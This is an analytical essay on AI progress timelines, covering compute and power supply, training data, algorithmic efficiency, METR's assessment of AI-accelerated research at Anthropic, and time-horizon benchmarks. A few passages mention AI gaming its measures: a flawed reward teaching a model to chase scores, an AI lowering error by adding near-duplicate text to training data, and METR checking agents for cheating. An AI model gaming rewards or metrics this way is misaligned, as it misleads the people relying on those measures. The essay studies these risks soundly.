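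Dylan Patel also expects total capital spending to rise from a little over $1 trillion this year to more than $2 trillion in 2028, or at least 1.4-fold a year. With the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured, this would buy about 2.1 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. So even this forecast, which most people would call bullish, suggests slower growth than today's 2.5-fold a year.

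### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency puts 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours and attributes roughly three quarters of the increase to AI. Growth is held back by waits for grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, memory, and the packaging that joins processors to memory. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data center capacity than the grids can support, and they won't build all of it.

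Three quarters of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant 44 gigawatts. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder. If AI's power supply grows from roughly 10 gigawatts to 54 in five years, it grows about 40% a year. Epoch AI has estimated that leading hardware also does about 40% more computing per watt each year. Together, these gains allow computing power to grow about twofold a year. This is a rough estimate, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already gives a figure of "tens of gigawatts" in July. But it is close to the figure from Dylan Patel's spending forecast, so it seems reasonable to expect annual growth nearer to twofold than 2.5-fold for the rest of the decade.

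Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that people exaggerate the problem. It says American electricity supply barely grew for years mainly because demand barely grew, and that AI companies can afford sources of power that other customers would find too expensive. Dylan Patel's numbers support the second point. He puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year uses about $600,000 of electricity. If that price tripled, the total cost would rise by around a tenth. A company with customers waiting would readily pay that for gas turbines, for instance, or solar panels with batteries.

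Data centers could also use spare capacity on the existing grid, because utilities build it for the few hottest and coldest days of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) calculates that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back by the equivalent of about 22 hours of full use a year.

Epoch AI's argument is convincing about price but less so about time. More money can't get a turbine built immediately when manufacturers' order books are full, and a year's wait for a transformer can delay a data center by a year. Still, Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. As of September 2026, the largest operating site, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Electricity seems more likely to delay growth than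 to stop it, at least for the next few years.

### Text

Developers can't order more human writing as they can other resources. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

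According to the Chinchilla result, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so with 300 trillion tokens, a developer could train a model with 15 trillion weights using 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that amount of compute around the start of 2028.

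But companies don't follow the recommendation. They train smaller models on far more text, because small models cost less to run. Leading models have used up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to model size, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). At that extreme, 300 trillion tokens would be just enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is less than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A company may therefore be short of text already or have another year or two, depending on the ratio it uses.

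One remedy is synthetic data, text that a model writes for other models to learn from. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of models learned mainly from the output of the last, rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, and the text eventually turned into nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models don't collapse if developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. This doesn't establish how much a model can learn from synthetic text, which Patel and Han call a crucial question but didn't test. If synthetic text adds little, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no active reason to think so.

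Reinforcement learning needs much less text. When a program can check the model's attempts at a problem, the supply of training data depends on compute and the number of such problems. The three Claude Sonnet models in the table above improved by more than 10 points this way with no change in loss. Genewein and colleagues think that this kind of experience, in simulations and in the real world, may help AI overcome the shortage of text relatively smoothly.

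Reinforcement learning is less efficient than pretraining, though. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 100,000 tokens and learn only that the attempt failed, which is at most one bit of information. Someone also has to build the practice environments. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of them and that a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores and misbehave. And for many kinds of work, like deciding which research question to ask, no program can check the answer. A shortage of human text probably won't stop progress in mathematics or programming, but it could matter more in fields where human writing is the main record of what good work looks like.

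### Better methods

Most of the arithmetic so far assumes fixed methods, but methods have improved quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite a roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The gains come mostly from many small changes. For modern models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper places models evaluated on different tests on a common scale, then compares how much training compute was needed in different years to reach the same point on it.

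Combined with 2.5-fold yearly growth in chips, the sixfold yearly gain increases effective compute 15-fold a year. At that rate, the millionfold increase that halves the error under the 2020 formula would take about five years, compared with 15 years from chip growth alone.

Kaplan now thinks that methods matter more than the size of training runs. He co-founded Anthropic after the 2020 paper and is now its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published the losses of Anthropic's models and argued that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Sam McCandlish, the second author of the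 2020 paper, who now also works at Anthropic, added that many took considerably less.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Most of this year's Claude models, at under 10²⁶ operations, therefore used less than five times as much compute. If they had followed the fivefold yearly trend since then, they would have used more than a hundred times as much as GPT-4. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle do 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

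This is evidence against the view that AI improves only because companies keep making training runs larger, but it's weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶, as Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Second, companies use compute for more than final training runs. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

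OpenAI's losses are consistent with fast-improving methods, but they may also reflect a one-time catch-up. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then got the benefit of two years of accumulated research and unused compute all at once when it fixed the problem. If gw is right, part of the drop won't recur. But Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, from 0.250 for the model it released in April to 0.225 for an unreleased one in November, so OpenAI's backlog can't explain all of the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same chart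 plotted against training compute instead of time. Without that, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of either drop came from methods.

### Where the improvements come from

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, and data may be the larger part. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

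In 2019, the training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers had scrapes of the whole internet and were training separate models to pick out the most useful pages. The gains from better text and from better training recipes were almost independent, so a better recipe helped about as much on the old text as on the new.

Patel and Han argue that much architecture research made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, so they warn against dismissing it as mostly a waste of time. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times smaller than 10²⁶, can't detect that benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

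The total gain in Patel and Han's results also matters for forecasts. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At threefold a year, the gain would have been over 700-fold, and at sixfold, over 46,000-fold. Some of this gap may come from secret methods and reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han did not include, but a good part is probably due to scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small models and could account for less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

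In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of the effect, in which a design saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. If much of algorithmic progress is like this, part of the sixfold yearly gain depends on companies training ever larger models, and the gain would shrink if they stopped.

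Research also uses compute directly, for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling experimental compute with the same researchers makes progress 37% faster, and halving it makes progress 27% slower. The exponents are guesses, but few researchers would deny that both inputs matter.

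### What is left of the skeptics' case

The evidence supports the claim about exponential resources well for prediction error, and it also supports the expectation that growth in chips will slow. Growth in computing power has already dropped from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, and the spending and electricity forecasts both imply about twofold. Anyone who extends the fivefold growth of training runs into the 2030s is probably overoptimistic, unless they can explain where the chips would come from.

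Progress won't necessarily end soon, because methods have contributed at least as much of the growth as chips. On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold gain from methods contributes 53% of the growth and a fivefold increase in training compute contributes 47%. If compute grows only 2.5-fold while methods still improve sixfold, the methods' share rises to 66%. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the share is 60% or 80%.

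If the skeptics are right, how long AGI is delayed depends on whether progress in methods slows along with progress in chips. The table shows how long it would take to reach 1,000 times today's effective compute. That target is arbitrary, since nobody knows how much compute AGI needs.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from methods | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (now) | 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 |
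| 2-fold | 6-fold | 2.8 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 3.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold (the small models of Patel and Han) | 6.6 |
| None | 1.9-fold | 10.8 |

A slowdown in chips alone barely changes the forecast date. If methods also slow down, the wait could double or quadruple, moving a forecast of mid-2029 to between 2032 and 2037. The best resource-based argument for longer timelines is therefore that better methods depend on growing compute and better data, both of which will be harder to get. This argument would be much weaker if AI took over enough of the research to keep methods improving while the supply of chips grew more slowly.

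## Could AI that does AI research get around these limits?

A company that needs more chips has to wait for suppliers, but if AI could do the research, the company could add researchers in an afternoon. The methods those researchers found would produce better AI, which would do still more research.

People disagree about how much of this feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense is already happening, so the dispute is about how strong the feedback is.

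### A simple growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Let R be research input, the amount of work that goes into finding better methods. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast A rises, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the amount of research makes progress only 52% faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work and queue for the same chips. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement the same researchers can make in a year. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts it by 29%.

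With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore come at regular intervals if λ equals β, faster and faster if λ is larger, and more and more slowly if β is larger. The table starts from a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, roughly the recent rate, so the first doubling takes 4.6 months.

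| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The same | 3.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 32% longer | 18 years |

In the first row, the equation gives infinite efficiency in just under six years. Physical limits make that impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

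A 7% speedup per doubling is fairly gradual, though. The sudden takeoff in many scenarios comes mostly from a jump in research speed at the start. If a company replaced its human researchers with an AI workforce that did a hundred times as much research, progress would immediately be about 16 times faster (100^0.6). Ten doublings would then take about two months in the first row and 14 months in the last. In the last row, progress slows from the start and returns to its pace before the replacement by the tenth doubling, but by then methods are a thousand times as efficient.

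### Estimates of λ and β

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to speed up, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI research, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. The ratios in the first and last rows of the table, 1.2 and 0.6, are both within that range.

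Past ratios are hard to apply to AI because chips and researchers used to increase together. In Tadepalli's model, which uses a guessed exponent of 0.55 for research labor, a historical ratio of 1.5 drops to about 0.8 if chips stop increasing, because only the labor part of the effect remains. But this simple model leaves out that better methods make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which would raise the ratio again.

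Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline version suggests that it can do so fairly easily, in which case a million AI researchers would speed up progress enormously. A second version, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, suggests that labor can hardly replace compute at all, so those researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

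Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, understandably call the evidence in this debate shakier than most people realize, since the same data have produced such different results. They want researchers to run experiments instead. According to the METR note, the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. In August, METR was able to examine that link inside a company.

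### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free tokens.

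Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called the estimate highly uncertain and said that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised them.

Their benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's combined index of tests. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR's researchers changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across tasks, their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

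With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If 1.4 is closer to the truth, a year now brings only as much progress as about 17 months did before.

The data might also show a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Newer unreleased models make that hard to argue, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forum commenter replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a 1.63-fold faster trend also fits quite well. Some of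 the acceleration therefore does seem to be lasting, but how much depends a lot on how one fits the trend lines.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR's team guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but they think factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues infer from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

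Anthropic's employees have no consensus on the share. One told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

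Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, METR writes, used it on "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is perhaps the most important one for timelines.

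Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

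According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it a little less likely that they found one because they expected to. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected much less, a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Why a twofold speedup takes much more than twofold help

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

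First, effective compute grows through better methods and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Second, finding better methods takes labor and experimental compute. If the two matter about equally, the labor speedup has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the labor speedup would have to be roughly tenfold, but stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

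In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about twelvefold on average. This agrees well with Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, based his estimate on code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code is as good as before and no wordier, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

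None of this settles whether λ is larger than β. In the growth model with λ at 0.6, a tenfold increase in research at first makes progress about four times as fast, whatever β is. If the help from AI then stays at tenfold and nothing else grows, progress slows to its old pace after a further fourfold gain in efficiency with β at 1, or a 16-fold gain with β at 0.5. Anthropic's speedup is about a year old and the help from AI is still increasing, so the speedup is consistent with either value of β.

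Similarly, Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, labor adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. The first stage now looks much stronger to him. In the second, a twofold speedup with no matching increase in the growth of compute rules out the strictest version of the compute objection, that extra labor is nearly useless without more chips. Compute could still become a bottleneck a bit later, which Davidson thinks was always the more plausible version.

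### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of work at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest level, means that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while humans supervise.

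The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No category had reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Such a curve can easily flatten if the remaining work is harder, as it usually is when companies automate the easy parts first. Claude also did the grading, which could bias the results. The larger problem is that the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research progresses. If people still make the one decision in a hundred that determines whether a training run succeeds, Claude could lead the other 99% of the work and the company's progress would still be limited by how quickly people make that decision.

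OpenAI has published mainly usage data. In September, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now write more code and run more experiments, but warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

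Dwarkesh Patel notes that over the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. That is nearly three doublings in three months, in line with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's agents also run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human researcher's workday. Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that this counts running time rather than discoveries, so an agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds something.

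Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, uses AI companies' own data to argue against short timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he says that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real internal work are about 33 times shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. For Google, the gap is 41-fold. These agents may still save a researcher a lot of time, but the gap is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how much research AI can take over.

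### From checkable mathematics to AI research

Patel expects AI to take over AI research soon, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. AI excels at problems where a computer can check the answer, because it can try a huge number of approaches and learn from the ones that work. But it is weak at proposing new theories, which matters a lot in mathematics because mathematicians care about a conjecture largely for the understanding that comes from proving it.

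Patel argues that AI research, unlike mathematics, puts results ahead of understanding. A company wants a training method that gives a better model for the same compute, even if nobody understands why it works. Deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. An AI that works through thousands of small ideas and combines them would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

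His main example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, made training easier to run in parallel. If Douglas is right, the field lost two years because nobody combined ideas that were already known, and AI systems that work without tiring could do this routinely. Patel imagines models that are not yet general but are very good at machine learning research, and that compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

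#### Experiments need compute

A computer can often check a proof in minutes, but a company can only find out whether a training method works by training a model with it. Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one. Researchers with ten times as many ideas will want to run ten times as many experiments, but they won't have ten times as many chips just because they have more ideas.

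AI could partly get around these limits by choosing experiments better. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that learned as much from half the compute would speed up progress by 37%, the same as doubling the chips for experiments. But an experiment has only so much waste to remove, and skill at choosing small experiments may not carry over to the largest and most expensive runs.

#### Metrics, and who chooses them

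The AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that Patel skips the difficult first step of defining a metric that the AI can't game. She thinks that turning vague concepts into such metrics is most of the work of building AGI. For example, an AI that has to lower a model's error on a hidden collection of text might add very similar text to the training data. The error would fall, but the model would be no better at anything else.

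Patel replies that good metrics already exist. Prediction error on unseen text has long guided pretraining. Other metrics apply however a model is built, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how fast a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that real advances in learning show up on many metrics at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. The methods behind reasoning models, developed on school mathematics and simple programming, were useful elsewhere too.

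The second argument is better than the first. Prediction error doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which put o3 ahead of GPT-4.5, and it can't be used to compare models trained on different text. Having many metrics makes gaming harder, since a trick that inflates one will probably fail on the others. The transformer example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, though, because people forget the methods that improved only a single score.

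Someone also has to notice when a metric no longer measures anything useful and replace it. METR tested something close to this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which its own researchers scored. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

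For now, people can decide what is worth measuring, and a few good metrics might keep thousands of AI researchers busy for months. So this weakness would limit the speedup but not prevent it.

#### Good data are expensive

Wu also objects that metrics need data and practice environments, which people have to build. Patel accepts that data account for much of AI's progress, but says machine learning researchers do most of the work on data and need no expertise in other fields. In the public datasets he and Han studied, the improvements came mainly from better ways to filter text and write synthetic text, and an AI that can do machine learning research could find such improvements too.

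That is a good answer for pretraining, but their study left out reinforcement learning. To build an environment that teaches a model to plan a clinical trial, for example, a company needs to know what a good trial looks like, and the evidence may take years to arrive. Patel's reply is therefore strongest for the skills used in AI research. If AI first becomes superhuman at those, it might discover ways to learn other skills from far fewer examples. Patel is counting on this, but nobody has shown it yet.

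In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three researchers outside the largest companies discuss what would most likely prevent superintelligence by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, suggests that each new model may catch up with people in some areas while its weaker judgment in others still holds the research back. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wonders how far the current approach is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Beren Millidge of Zyphra describes a scenario in which models master everything people can put into a benchmark but never generalize beyond it. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

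### Would AI only fill the gaps?

Dettmers rejects the feedback argument altogether. He expects progress to keep requiring exponential resources no matter who does the research, and thinks a superintelligence would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier. In the growth model, this amounts to saying β is well above λ.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot takes the low-hanging fruit, and people have to climb for the rest. A robot with a fixed reach brings in one large harvest and then has little left to do. But if part of the harvest pays for a taller robot, the amount left for people keeps shrinking, at a rate that depends on how much taller each new robot is.

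AI research may also have more easy discoveries to make than Dettmers supposes. If Douglas is right, the transformer could have been found two years earlier, and Dettmers himself considers it close to the best possible design. Finding it then would have counted as filling a gap between known ideas, but it would also have advanced the frontier by two years.

Even if Dettmers is right that the gains run out, automating AI research would still shorten the wait. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that. If computing power grows twofold a year and methods improve only threefold, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 3.9 years, as calculated earlier. If AI doubles the pace at which methods improve, they improve ninefold a year, and the wait drops to 2.4 years with the same growth in computing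 power.

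## What do tests of AI systems show, and what do they miss?

Many of the shortest timelines are based on extending the trend in one chart, METR's plot of the time horizons of leading AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. Time horizons have grown quickly and fairly steadily, but nearly all the tasks used to measure them are software tasks with answers that a program can check.

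### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times with much the same instructions and tools, and reviewers check whether the agent cheated.

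AI agents usually fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half, and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

The forum commenter tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

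An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but its odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and agents typically finish several times faster. The people in the comparison are METR's contractors, who are more like new hires than experienced employees because they have never seen the project before.

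### When would AI do a month of work?

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Williams puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months, citing METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

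A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 73 times GPT-5's 50% horizon, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon takes 8.6. Counting from August 2025, the dates come out like this:

| Doubling time | Month-long task at 50% success | Month-long task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2029 | August 2030 |
| 4 months | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 3 months | February 2027 | October 2027 |

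The choice of doubling time changes the projected date by about two years, and requiring an 80% success rate adds another 7 to 17 months. Two people using the same chart can therefore reach dates more than three years apart.

The forecast also depends on the starting point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5. Starting from there, a seven-month doubling time gives April 2028 instead of March 2029. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if GPT-5's horizon is exactly right, the doubling time between the two models could be from five weeks to five months. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she found that much too conservative.

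The long-run trend in METR's data is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that error would shift forecast dates by about five months, which is small compared with the other disagreements. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the reanalysis couldn't test.

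### Why the measurements are getting worse

METR (2026) acknowledged that its January 2026 task suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's time horizon chart, which it called the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

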